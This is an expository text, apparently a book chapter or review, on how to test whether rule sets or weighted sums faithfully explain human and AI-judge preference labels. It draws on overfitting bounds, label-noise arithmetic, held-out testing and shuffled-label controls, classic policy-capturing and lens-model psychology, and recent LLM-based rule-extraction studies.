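The short prompt "Is this hate speech?" works only because the language model already has a detailed notion of hate speech. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own bounds, which depend on what CLIP learned in training and can't account for how it learned it. For preference labels, the extreme case is the rule "choose the better answer". It takes very few bits to encode, and a capable AI judge might match most of a rater's labels with it. The judge might do equally well on held-out pairs, so the rule need not be overfitted. But nearly all the information is in the judge, and we learn almost nothing about the rater from the rule. A complete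 description length would have to include the information that the rule's reader adds.

These guarantees also require a reader whose verdicts don't depend on the labels. An analyst who can see the rater's choices can make the earlier rule "prefer detailed answers, unless the detail is excessive" produce any pattern of verdicts on n pairs, by choosing when detail counts as excessive. K is then 2^n, and the bound allows a shortfall of at least √(ln 2 / 2), or 59 points, however many labels there are. The rule "prefer the more detailed answer, up to 300 words" gives the analyst much less freedom to fit the labels, but judging the two rules by word count would wrongly rank it as the more flexible one because it is longer.

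### Random and systematic errors

Inconsistent labels make good rules harder to find. Let q be a rule's accuracy if the rater never slipped, and suppose a share η of the labels then flip at random. The rule matches a label if it was right and the label stayed put, or if it was wrong and the label flipped:

q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η = ½ + (1 − 2η)(q − ½)

When labels flip at random with probability η, the distance of a rule's agreement rate from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2η. The rater of the hundred pairs behaves like someone who always prefers the longer answer but whose labels flip 20% of the time, so the factor is 0.6. Agreement falls from 100% to 80% for Rule A, "prefer the longer answer", and from 90% to 74% for Rule B, "prefer the answer with more facts". Rule A's lead shrinks from ten points to six.

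By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of labels needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse square of that margin. Randomly flipping a fraction η of the labels shrinks the margin to 1 − 2η times its original size, so detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, and 25 times at 40%.

Flipped labels lower the measured accuracy of a good rule but not the accuracy that worthless rules reach by chance. A rule that would match 75% of clean labels matches about 65% after 20% of them flip. With 65 labels, that is below the 68% expected from the luckiest of 400 worthless rules, so the search will often pick a worthless rule. With 1,000 labels, the good rule is ten points ahead of the luckiest worthless one. If every label is equally likely to flip, the true order of the rules doesn't change, so enough labels will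 reveal the best one. If the rater makes mistakes mostly on close pairs, the order can change, because rules that help predict close pairs lose more measured accuracy than rules that help predict easy ones.

Unlike random errors, systematic errors don't average out as more labels are added. For example, someone hired to reward accurate answers might be unable to check technical claims and always pick the longer answer on technical topics. Each new label on those topics makes the rule "on technical topics, prefer the longer answer" look more certain. A rule set that includes it will describe the labels with high fidelity, even though the employer wanted a different standard. Someone can identify this habit as an error only by comparing the choices with verified answers. Almost all the errors of an AI judge run at temperature 0 are systematic, such as the small Qwen model's preference for one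 position.

An analyst shouldn't dismiss every label that the rules fail to match as noise. Some mismatches may come from a consistent habit that no rule on the list covers, and an auditor wants a rule set to expose such habits. Retests can help to distinguish these habits from noise.

### From training labels to held-out pairs

Clifford and colleagues measured how much accuracy such rules lose on new pairs, using three public collections of preference labels and six language models. The models worked from 520 or 800 labels per collection, and another 128 or 400 were held out. Merging similar candidates left 100 rules for each combination of model and collection. A step-by-step search then selected 30, each time adding the rule that most improved a majority vote on the training labels. The averages for several executors, the procedures that turn the rules into one verdict, were as follows.

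| Executor | Training labels | Held-out pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the rules | 69.5% | 60.7% | 8.8 |
| Many small decision trees combined | 68.8% | 61.3% | 7.5 |
| One decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 5.2 |
| Most accurate applicable rule decides | 65.2% | 60.1% | 5.1 |
| AI judge that reads the rules | 66.4% | 64.5% | 1.9 |

Majority vote was 19.5 points better than guessing on the training labels but only 10.7 points better on held-out pairs, so its advantage shrank by 45%. This was the largest drop, as expected, because the search was optimising majority vote. The 8.8-point drop was still much smaller than the 20 points that the bound allows for 800 labels, because the bound covers the worst case. The AI judge had only a small drop, probably because it adds its own preferences, which were not fitted to these labels. Its small drop is therefore weak evidence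 that the rules are sound.

In a separate comparison, Clifford and colleagues replaced the search with a simpler method that selected the rules with the largest surplus of correct votes over incorrect ones. In training, the majority vote of the rules was correct 70.5% of the time with the search and 66.8% with the simpler method. On held-out pairs, the search did slightly worse, at 61.5% compared with 62.7%. The researchers suggest that the search slightly overfitted the training votes. They still prefer it because the simpler method selected many rules with nearly the same meaning.

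Individual rules can lose much more accuracy on held-out pairs than the set as a whole. For the language model DeepSeek v3.1 Chat on AlpacaEval, one of the three collections, the 30 selected rules had an average accuracy of 88.0% in training and 59.4% on held-out pairs. Accuracy fell because the rules applied to so few pairs. The median rule applied to about two of the 520 training pairs, and the median training accuracy was 100%, but random guessing would get both of two pairs right a quarter of the time. At least half of the 30 rules applied to none of the held-out pairs, so the held-out data could not test them.

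The researchers also tried a refined procedure that discards rules with low coverage or accuracy early and rewrites doubtful ones. It reduced the drop for majority vote from 8.8 to 5.6 points, and accuracy on held-out pairs was 64.6%. It also chose from only 50 candidates instead of 100, which in itself makes it less likely to select rules that fit by chance.

### Rule sets from nine and twelve labels

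In their main experiments on human preferences, Findeis and colleagues tested rules on pairs they had not used to generate the rules. They made an exception for two Chatbot Arena users, chosen because their preferences differed, who had supplied twelve and nine labels. For each user, a language model produced three rules from the labels, and an AI judge used those rules to predict the same labels. Over six runs, the judge matched 93.1% of the twelve labels and 94.4% of the nine.

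Without any rules, the judge matched 83.3% of the first user's labels and 88.9% of the second's. With the rules, it matched about 1.2 more labels for the first user and half a label more for the second. The instructions for writing the rules made memorisation easier, because they required rules specific to the samples, in the form "select x over y if z", and ruled out generic ones.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that testing on the same labels may lead to overfitting. They consider this acceptable because they wanted to explain the preferences in this dataset, not to build a model that generalises. They also say that using few rules limits overfitting.

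This defence is reasonable for a summary, since someone who wants to know what distinguished the winners in twelve comparisons can look at only those twelve. But the paper frames the task as compression, and by that standard the result is poor, because twelve labels contain at most 12 bits of information and just naming three rules from a list of 400 takes 23. The paper also concludes that the rules "successfully capture individual differences", a claim about the users that goes beyond the 21 labels.

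That claim rests on each user's rules doing worse on the other user's labels. The first user's rules matched 79.6% of the second user's choices, and the second user's rules matched 83.3% of the first's. But rules that only fit noise in one user's labels would also do worse on another user's. A fairer test would be to write rules from eleven of the twelve labels and check them on the one left out, leaving out each label in turn. With twelve labels, this would give only a rough estimate, but it would at least distinguish rules that capture a user's taste from rules that only fit the labels they were written from.

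The paper applies the same defence to two groups of people from different regions, with 30 and 80 labels. The groups' own rules matched 77.2% and 61.5% of these labels, against 58.3% and 57.1% for the judge without rules. By chance, the best of 400 worthless rules would be expected to match about 76% of 30 labels and two thirds of 80. Scores of this size, on the labels used to find the rules, therefore can't show whether the rules are worthless, but the first group's apparent taste for concise answers may well be real.

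### Held-out pairs and multiple tests

Testing on held-out pairs is the simplest protection because the size of the search no longer matters. Once the analyst has settled on one rule set, K is 1 for the new pairs. About 600 of them then give the same 5-point guarantee that would require 12,300 training labels when choosing 30 rules from 100. The guarantee is 11 points with 128 held-out pairs and 6 points with 400.

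The advantage depends on using the held-out pairs only once. An analyst who tries 20 versions on them and reports the best is searching again, and needs about 1,200 pairs for the same guarantee. Pairs that contain the same answer or come from the same conversation should all go on the same side of the division, so dividing the data at random may not be enough.

If analysts tested 400 worthless rules individually to see which were genuine, about 20 would pass by chance at the usual 5% significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0125%. To pass at that threshold, a rule that applies to every pair must match at least 48 of 65 labels, or 74%. With 1,000 labels, 56% is enough.

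The correction rejects any rule that applies to fewer than 13 pairs, even if the rule gets every pair right. This is because a coin toss gets 12 out of 12 right once in 4,096 attempts, and the threshold is one in 8,000. By comparison, the default filter of Findeis and colleagues keeps rules that apply to at least 10% of the data. In a set of 65 pairs, that is seven pairs, and about three of 400 worthless rules would get all seven right by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of worthless rules among those accepted. It suits a first screening, if the accepted rules are then checked against new labels. Neither correction is valid if the language model wrote a rule to explain some of the same pairs used to test it.

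### Shuffled labels and made-up raters

A shuffled-label control measures how well the search can fit choices that have no link to the texts. The analyst randomly reassigns the rater's choices among the pairs and runs the entire search again. Any training accuracy on the shuffled labels is due to luck or to a lopsided mix of verdicts. The rerun has to include the step in which the language model writes candidate rules. Findeis and colleagues and Clifford and colleagues both prompt the model for a given number of rules that explain each choice, with no option to answer that there is no reason. A model that follows these prompts will write equally fluent rules for random choices.

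Direct tests of whether explanations overfit noisy preference labels are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from Akinwande and colleagues, who flipped the labels of a growing share of their training images. Accuracy on the training images and on new ones fell together, so the search for prompts could not memorise the false labels. This is reassuring for large samples, but it is much weaker evidence about a preference dataset with 65 labels, because the same method overfitted heavily when it had only 200 images.

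Several studies of preferences have used shuffling on simpler predictors. In *Style over Substance* (2026), a predictor given only the names of the models that wrote two descriptions scored 65.5 at guessing which description people preferred. When the researchers shuffled the names relative to the labels and retrained the predictor, it scored 47.3. The paper uses this score as its baseline instead of a theoretical chance level. The 18-point difference is good evidence of a real association between which model wrote a description and whether people preferred it, though the paper cautions that it doesn't establish how people formed their judgements.

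How to shuffle labels depends on what should stay the same. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), which trains models on another model's choices, permutes the chosen sides among the prompts, so the number of choices for each side doesn't change. If a rater picks the first answer 90% of the time, 90% of the shuffled labels also favor the first answer, and a rule set gets no credit for learning that preference. A stricter control in the same paper also matches the available answers and prompt difficulty, and differs from the original choices in exactly half the cases.

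Shuffling individual labels can understate how much win rates vary by chance if the same items appear in many pairs. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by shuffling whole rankings. The researchers put the items in a random order, settled every comparison by that order, and recorded how often items with each feature won. They repeated this 25,000 times. The simulated choices are as consistent with one another as those of a rater with a fixed ranking, but any apparent preference for a feature is due to chance. A real win rate counts as evidence of a preference only if it lies outside the range of the simulated win rates.

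Restrictiveness tests a whole class of explanations before anyone looks at the real labels, whereas shuffling tests a search on one dataset. It is the average error of the class on artificial data. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) draw this data at random, within sensible limits such as people preferring more money to less. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* expresses the average error as a share of the largest that any theory could have. Scores range from 0 for a theory that can fit everything to 1 for a theory that makes a single fixed prediction.

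For rule sets, the class might be "any one of these 400 rules". On random labels, a fixed rule is wrong half the time on average, so the largest possible average error is 50%. If the 400 rules are independent and apply to every case, the best rule's average error is about 5% with nine labels, 32% with 65 and 45% with 1,000. Dividing these errors, before rounding, by 50% gives the class a restrictiveness of 0.10, 0.63 and 0.91. The rule about excessive detail has a restrictiveness of 0 at any sample size if the analyst applying it can see the labels.

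The choice of artificial data matters as much as the formula. Random labels are an easy test, because a short list of rules can't fit a thousand of them. A harder test would simulate raters who each consistently reward a random mixture of traits, such as length, politeness and the use of examples. If 30 rules can be chosen to fit most of these simulated raters well, a good fit to a real rater is weak evidence of which traits that person rewards.

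## Statistical models of human judges

Long before anyone asked a language model to write rules, psychologists were explaining people's verdicts with a much stiffer instrument, a weighted sum of a few numbers. Their method, policy capturing, starts with cases that the researcher has reduced to a handful of cues, such as test scores or symptoms. A judge rates a large number of these cases. (The literature uses "judge" for anyone who gives verdicts, including clinicians and students.) The researcher then uses regression to find the weights with which the cues best reproduce the ratings:

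J = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

J is the rating, X₁ to Xₖ are the values of the k cues, and e is the part of the rating that the weighted sum misses. Researchers treat the weights b₁ to bₖ as the judge's policy. They measure fit by R, the correlation between the weighted sum and the ratings, which is 0 if the sum doesn't predict the ratings at all and 1 if it predicts them perfectly. With nine cues, the regression has ten numbers to adjust, so it has far less room to overfit than a search through hundreds of candidate rules.

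For the rater of the hundred pairs, who picks the longer answer 80% of the time, an analyst can score each choice +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second. The two cues, which answer is longer and which has more facts, are scored the same way. If each order of the answers is equally common, the regression gives length a weight of 0.6 and facts a weight of 0. That separates Rule A from Rule B much more sharply than raw agreement did, but the result depends on the ten pairs in which the cues disagree. If the rater had chosen the longer answer in six of them instead of eight, the weights would have been 0.4 for length and 0.2 for facts, and the analyst would have described the rater as also caring about information.

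R is only 0.6 here, although no formula could do better. Psychologists correct for the judge's inconsistency by dividing R by the square root of the judge's reliability, which is the correlation between two sets of the judge's ratings of the same cases. This judge's reliability is 0.36, and its square root is 0.6, so the corrected R is 1. The noise ceiling also accounts for this inconsistency.

### Hoffman's judges

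In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from profiles of nine cues, then rate the same profiles again several days later. For Judge 15, a weighted sum of the cues predicted the ratings with an R of 0.948. The reliability of the ratings was 0.876, and correcting for it gives an R slightly above 1. Sampling error must have contributed, since a true correlation can't exceed 1, but the weighted sum captured practically all of this judge's repeatable variation. For Judge 18, the corrected R was 0.907, which left 17.7% of the repeatable variation unexplained. On profiles outside the fitting sample, the uncorrected R was 0.937 for Judge 15 and 0.837 for Judge 18, close to the original values, so neither result looks like overfitting. However, Hoffman chose the two judges as illustrations, so they don't show how common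 either kind of judge is.

Hoffman also tried to improve on the weighted sum. A counselling psychologist had explained in an interview how he rated sociability from eight personality scales, and he described many conditions, such as counting the scales for change and affiliation only if both were quite high or both quite low. Hoffman turned this account into a formula that multiplied the paired scales together and discounted middling scores. The formula correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scales correlated 0.91, so Hoffman's formula explained about five percentage points less of the variation in the ratings. Because the comparison involved only one psychologist, it supports only Hoffman's cautious conclusion that the added complexity brought no demonstrable gain.

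Hoffman was explicit that none of this showed how the judges thought. Suppose a judge's ratings match X + Y, where X and Y are two positive scores. They will match √(X² + Y² + 2XY) equally well, because the expression under the root is the square of X + Y. The second formula looks more elaborate, but the ratings can't show which one the judge used. Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemical formula can't distinguish them, but their crystals differ, and a mineralogist calls one a paramorph of the other. A paramorphic representation of a judge likewise predicts the verdicts without establishing how the judge reached them. In the terms used for rule sets, it is meant to have fidelity, but not necessarily process faithfulness.

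Hoffman thought a model could be good enough for science without resembling what goes on inside the organism. Such a model is enough for forecasting a judge's next verdict, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether a rater will behave differently on unfamiliar cases.

Regression weights can misrepresent a judge's policy even when the model fits well. In one of Hoffman's examples, a first cue correlates 0.4 with the judgement, a second cue has no correlation with it, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them weights of 0.800 and −0.566. The second cue gets a large negative weight because it cancels a part of the first cue that is irrelevant to the judgement. The same correlations would produce the same weights even if the judge had never seen the second cue. Hoffman proposed multiplying each cue's weight by its own correlation with the judgement and dividing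 by R². These relative weights add up to 1, and in this example they are 1 for the first cue and 0 for the second.

### The lens model

Policy capturing needs no correct answers. If the researcher does have them, a second regression can predict the truth from the same cues, and the two sets of weights can be compared. This is the idea of the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik and in which the judge sees the truth only through the cues. An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

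r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- **r_a** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the truth.
- **R_s** is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge.
- **R_e** is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
- **G** is the correlation between those two sums, and shows how well the judge's weights suit the task.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

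A judge can be easy to predict and still be wrong most of the time, either because they weight the cues badly (low G) or because the cues predict the truth poorly (low R_e).

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) applied the equation to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Paul Meehl, who collected the data, picked this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any single score, so the task should be a hard test for a weighted sum.

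| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum predicts the judge (R_s) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Weighted sum predicts the diagnosis (R_e) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Match between the two sums (G) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Match between the leftovers (C) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of the judge (r_a) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the judge's formula (G·R_e) | 0.31 | 0.33 |

An R_s of 0.77 means the formula matches the clinician's judgements fairly well. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it would put two randomly chosen patients in the same order as the clinician about 78% of the time. The formula was also slightly better than the clinician at predicting the diagnosis, and this held for 25 of the 29 clinicians. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, it still held for 72% of the clinicians. He attributes this to clinicians having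 bad days, which add random error to their judgements. The formula keeps the clinician's weights without that error.

In the last column, however, the average of the 29 clinicians was a little more accurate than the formula fitted to it. Averaging also removes most of the random error, so the formula must have lost something valid. C supports this, since it would be near zero if the clinicians' departures from the weighted sum were only noise. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) later reanalysed Meehl's data with models that take account of how widely the scores within a profile are scattered. These models fitted the clinicians' judgements better than the weighted sum did, and the departures from linearity formed systematic patterns that made psychological sense. So the clinicians had responded to the shape of the profile, at least to some extent, even though a formula that ignored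 shape predicted their judgements well. Goldberg had remarked that using such formulas to explain how clinicians combine cues was probably somewhat inappropriate.

Similar figures were found well beyond the clinic. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens-model results from 259 task environments in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 environments from 86 papers.) On average, R_s was 0.80, the judges' accuracy was 0.55, and the accuracy of the formulas fitted to the judges was 0.64.

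Karelaia and Hogarth call R_s the judge's consistency, and conclude that people apply their own rules inconsistently. But R_s measures consistency only if the judge's rule is a weighted sum. Without retests like Hoffman's, we cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.80 and 1 is noise and how much is policy that the formula fails to capture.

### Why weighted sums fit so easily

Much of these formulas' success comes from arithmetic. *Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, 1974) and *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that weighted sums predict well even with rough or equal weights, as long as more of each cue always means a higher rating or always means a lower one.

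Suppose one judge weights three equally variable cues in the ratio 3:2:1 and another weights them equally. If the cues are uncorrelated, the two judges' ratings will correlate 0.93. If each pair of cues correlates 0.5, as test scores often do, the ratings will correlate 0.98. When Hoffman's two judges of intelligence repeated their ratings a few days later, their new ratings correlated only 0.84 and 0.88 with their old ones. Two people with quite different policies can thus agree with each other more closely than one person agrees with himself. A model's good fit to the ratings is therefore weak evidence of which policy produced them.

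The same arithmetic applies to lists of written rules. A majority vote among the rules is a sum with equal weights. This may be why majority votes in Clifford and colleagues' experiments predicted held-out pairs about as well as decision trees fitted to the same rules.

Sums also fit judges who don't add anything up. Consider a rater who decides whether an answer is fit to publish. If it contains an error, he rejects it at once. If it doesn't, he accepts it provided that it has either a source or an example. The three cues are freedom from error, a source and an example, each scored 1 or 0, and all eight combinations are equally common. Counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, the regression gives:

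predicted verdict = −0.25 + 0.75 × (no error) + 0.25 × (source) + 0.25 × (example)

The correlation (R) between the formula's predictions and the rater's verdicts is 0.86. The three combinations he accepts have predicted values of 0.75 or 1, and those he rejects have values of 0.5 or less, so the formula reproduces every verdict with any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.75.

The weights are a badly wrong description of the rater. He never looks for a source once he has found an error, and he gives no extra credit for a second merit. The weights imply that he gives an answer some credit for its source even if it contains an error, and that he cares three times as much about errors as about sources. Telling a writer that sources "count for 25%" would not help if their answer contained an error.

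Goldberg recounts an experiment close to this invented case. Yntema and Torgerson (1961) trained people on shapes with 180 combinations of size, form and colour. The correct answer depended on how the features combined rather than on adding them up. By the end of training, one person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones, while a weighted sum fitted to that person's answers correlated 0.89 with the correct ones. Because the experimenters had written the rule themselves, they knew that the weighted sum was not that rule, despite its high correlation.

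A good fit does rule out some policies. Suppose a rater prefers long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones. If all four combinations of length and difficulty are equally common, a weighted sum of the two cues has an R of exactly 0, because the rater's preference about length reverses between hard and easy questions. To fit this rater, the researcher would have to add the product of the two cues as a third term, or write the condition into a rule.

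### Bail hearings and Supreme Court votes

Some researchers have tested if-then rules directly against weighted sums. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models of bail decisions in two courts. One weighed the relevant information as due process would require. The other was a short sequence of yes-or-no checks on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had already decided, and it predicted the decisions better in both courts. Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck", and noted that these earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

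The judges did not necessarily go through a checklist, because a weighted sum can produce the same verdicts. Suppose the checklist is "restrict bail if the police, the prosecution or the previous bench did", and the judge stops at the first yes. Scoring each restriction as 1 and restricting bail whenever the total is at least 1 gives the same verdict in every case. A weighted sum can also match any longer fixed series of yes-or-no checks that can stop at any point with a verdict, as long as each check has more weight than all the later ones together. Dhami's weighting model must therefore have done worse than the checklist because of its particular cues and weights, since some other weighted sum would have matched the checklist exactly. This makes the finding about whose opinions predicted the decisions more secure than the finding about how the judges combined them. But the first finding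 doesn't show whether the judges deferred to the prosecution or reacted to the same unrecorded facts.

In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) compared the same kind of checklist with weighting models on 639 case files from traffic courts, and did not reproduce the checklist's superiority. They gave each model its best number of variables, tried several ways of ordering and weighting the variables, and tested the results on different subsets of the files. Sentencing traffic offenders is a different task from setting bail, so Dhami's result may still hold for her courts. But the traffic study suggests that which form of rule performs better can depend on how much freedom the researcher allows each.

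*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) set out to predict the outcome of every case argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2002. It compared a statistical model with a group of legal specialists, who made their predictions independently. All predictions were recorded before oral argument, so they could not have been fitted to the outcomes. The model used only general characteristics of each case. It consisted of classification trees, short series of branching questions that end in a predicted vote, which the team had built from the Justices' past decisions.

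Overall, the trees did better than the specialists. The specialists were good at predicting the most ideologically extreme Justices but had trouble with those in the centre. The trees did particularly well on cases about economic activity, while the specialists did comparatively better on cases about judicial power. Another possible baseline is to predict a reversal every time, since the Court reverses most of the rulings it reviews.

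These trees were short enough to read, but they can't describe the Justices' deliberation, because the team finished its forecasts before the Justices heard the arguments. Epstein (2004), in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*, explains that the model rests on the assumption that decisions depend largely on politics and case facts. Such a tree could predict well whether a Justice votes by ideology or sincerely applies a legal doctrine that happens to favour the same side. In a shorter paper from the project, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, the team therefore took no position on whether attitudes or law explain the votes.

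### Who chooses the cues

The most serious limit on policy capturing is that the experimenter decides what information the judge sees. If the judge sees nine numbers for each case, the study can provide evidence that a weighted sum of them is enough to predict the judgements. It can't show what the judge would have noticed in an interview, or whether the sum would still be enough if the judge saw a tenth number.

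Hoffman accepted this drawback deliberately. If each patient comes with different information, much of it unrecorded, nobody can tell how the clinician combined it, and in his view the question is then no longer scientific. He wanted every judge to have the same cues in the same numerical form, so that any repeatable difference in the ratings had to come from those cues.

Judges seem to use more information than the models include when they can get it. In the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, C averaged 0.03 when the experimenter supplied the cue values and 0.13 when the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. They infer that the judges relied on information missing from the researchers' models. C was also higher for experts than for novices (0.17 against 0.03). These averages come from different tasks as well as different people, so they can't measure how much information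 the models missed, but they suggest that more is missing in the kind of work that experts normally do.

Studying real decisions, as Leiser and Schatzberg, Ruger and colleagues, and Dhami all did, makes it hard to separate the effects of different cues, because the cues in real case files overlap. Serious charges go with long records, and a prosecutor who opposes bail has usually read the same file as the judge. Karelaia and Hogarth found some overlap in every field study whose cue overlap they could classify, and high overlap in about half of them, whereas 62% of the laboratory studies had none. When cues overlap, the estimated weights depend on the few cases where the cues diverge, as they did with the ten decisive pairs out of a hundred. Regression also fits one set of weights to all the cases, so it misses any judge who uses one cue when it is available and another when it isn't. Karelaia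 and Hogarth consider this a basic weakness of the method.

A rater comparing two chatbot answers is more like a clinician conducting an interview than one reading a sheet of scores. The answers have many features that might matter, most of these vary together, and nobody has listed the cues in advance.

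## Rules extracted from preference datasets

Policy capturing needs a list of cues, which it lacks for chatbot answers. Language models can now write that list. They can read pairs of answers, describe how they differ, and check each proposed difference against thousands of other pairs. Researchers have had the models work from the raters' choices, from the texts without the choices, and from reasons the models make up themselves.

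### From labels to a list of rules

In constitutional AI, a developer writes down some principles and a language model applies them to produce preference labels for training. Findeis and colleagues reverse the direction. They start with the labels and look for the principles that would best reproduce them:

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over all rule sets c with at most n rules

Here p_o are the original labels, and p_M(c) are the verdicts of a language model M with the rule set c in its prompt. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match, and n is usually five. The formula depends on M, so the best rule set is the best one for that model. A rule also gets credit for any choice M would have got right without it.

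Nobody can search every possible list, so the method approximates the best one in five steps.

1. **Proposing.** A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and writes several rules that would explain the choice. It does this under two different prompts, to get a wider range of rules.
2. **Clustering.** An embedding model converts each rule into a long list of numbers (an embedding), with similar numbers for similar meanings. A standard algorithm groups the rules whose numbers are close.
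3. **Sampling.** The method keeps one random rule from each group, which removes most near-duplicates.
4. **Testing.** A rule reader, here a language model, goes through the labelled pairs and says whether each rule favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. **Filtering.** The method drops rules that are wrong more often than right and rules with less than 10% coverage. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

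An AI judge then receives the final list and a pair of answers, and picks one.

Most of the benefit comes from the last two steps, testing and filtering. When Findeis and colleagues instead picked rules at random from the groups, agreement fell from 87% to 52% in one experiment and from 66% to 41% in another. The language model proposes many rules that sound sensible but don't fit the preference data.

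The ranking scores each rule separately, although the objective concerns the whole list. In the hundred pairs, "prefer the longer answer" has 80 correct votes and 20 incorrect, a surplus of 60, and "prefer the answer with more facts" has a surplus of 48. Suppose a third rule about citing sources applies to 20 pairs and is right on 15 of them, for a surplus of 10. A two-rule list would keep the length and facts rules, even though the facts rule adds nothing once the length rule is included. An optional second round of clustering helps only if the redundant rules are also worded similarly.

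### Planted rules

Nobody knows the true rules behind real raters' preferences, so Findeis and colleagues first made up raters whose rules they knew. They created three datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The first dataset used deliberately arbitrary rules, preferring cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed all the labels in the second. The table gives the average agreement over six runs for these datasets and for AlpacaEval, a collection of real human preferences.

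| Labels | Pairs scored | AI judge without rules | AI judge with extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, green, lemon | 30, same as used to find the rules | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 30, same | 100% | 92% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite, reversed | 30, same | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | 65, held out | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 65, held out | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 324, held out | 34% | 61% |

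The agreement figures for the planted rules deserve little weight, because the judge was scored on the same pairs the rules were extracted from. A small reward model with 400 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same 30 pairs, reached 100% on all three datasets, which it could do by memorisation alone. The wording of the extracted rules is better evidence, and it was often close to that of the planted rules. Because the planted rules produced the labels, comparing the two sets of rules is a direct test of process faithfulness, which no dataset of human choices allows.

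The test is easy, though, because each label followed from a single rule unrelated to the other two, whereas a real rater may weigh length against accuracy within one pair. Even so, lists of three rules did worse than lists of five on the cats, green and lemon data, probably because a list of three leaves no room for a duplicate or incorrect rule. Adding more rules beyond five helped less.

### Why the labels were reversed

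AlpacaEval has 648 pairs, each judged by four people, and Findeis and colleagues used the majority verdict as the label. They extracted rules from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others, so these results avoid the most obvious overfitting, unlike those for the rule sets extracted from nine and twelve labels.

The rules did not improve GPT-4o's agreement with the original labels. It matched 72.6% of the held-out labels without rules and 68.5% with them. Its developers had already trained it on similar human preferences, so its judgements already resembled the raters'. Such a judge would score about 70% whether the rules were good, poor or absent. The small drop may have occurred because GPT-4o focused on the five short rules in cases where its own fuller sense of quality would have done better.

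Reversing the labels removes this advantage. The judge's own preferences then give the wrong answer for most pairs, so agreement can rise only if the rules change its judgements. With rules from 65 labels, GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels rose from 27% to 66%, although the six runs ranged from 54% to 72%. With rules from 324 labels, tested on 324 held-out pairs, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The rules must therefore have conveyed some information about the labels.

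The extracted rules may have given the judge little information. Inverting each verdict that GPT-4o gave without rules matches 72% of the reversed labels in the smaller test, and should match about 66% in the larger one. That amounts to a single instruction, "choose the answer you would normally reject", and it does better than the five extracted rules. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the rules might work in a similar way. A few principles that go against the model's preferences could bring out an "opposite persona", which then picks contrary answers even in pairs that no rule covers. Their finding that agreement rose to 70% when they left duplicate rules in the list fits this idea, since duplicates add emphasis but no content. The reversed test shows that a list of rules can reverse the judge's preferences, but measuring how much of the raters' particular taste the list contains would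 require human labels that neither the judge's usual preferences nor their reverse can predict well.

The main experiments also used old models, versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o from 2024. The reversed rules raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement only from 36% to 39%. A current model might follow such rules more closely, but its default preferences might also be harder to override, so agreement could be higher or lower.

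### Single rules on 13,000 pairs

Individual extracted rules can also help find biases in a dataset. Findeis and colleagues hand-picked the rules that looked like biases from the 400 they had tested on 1,000 pairs, then tested these on about 13,000 pairs from three collections. GPT-4o-mini applied the rules to the pairs. With a test this large, the results for rules with high coverage are unlikely to be due to chance.

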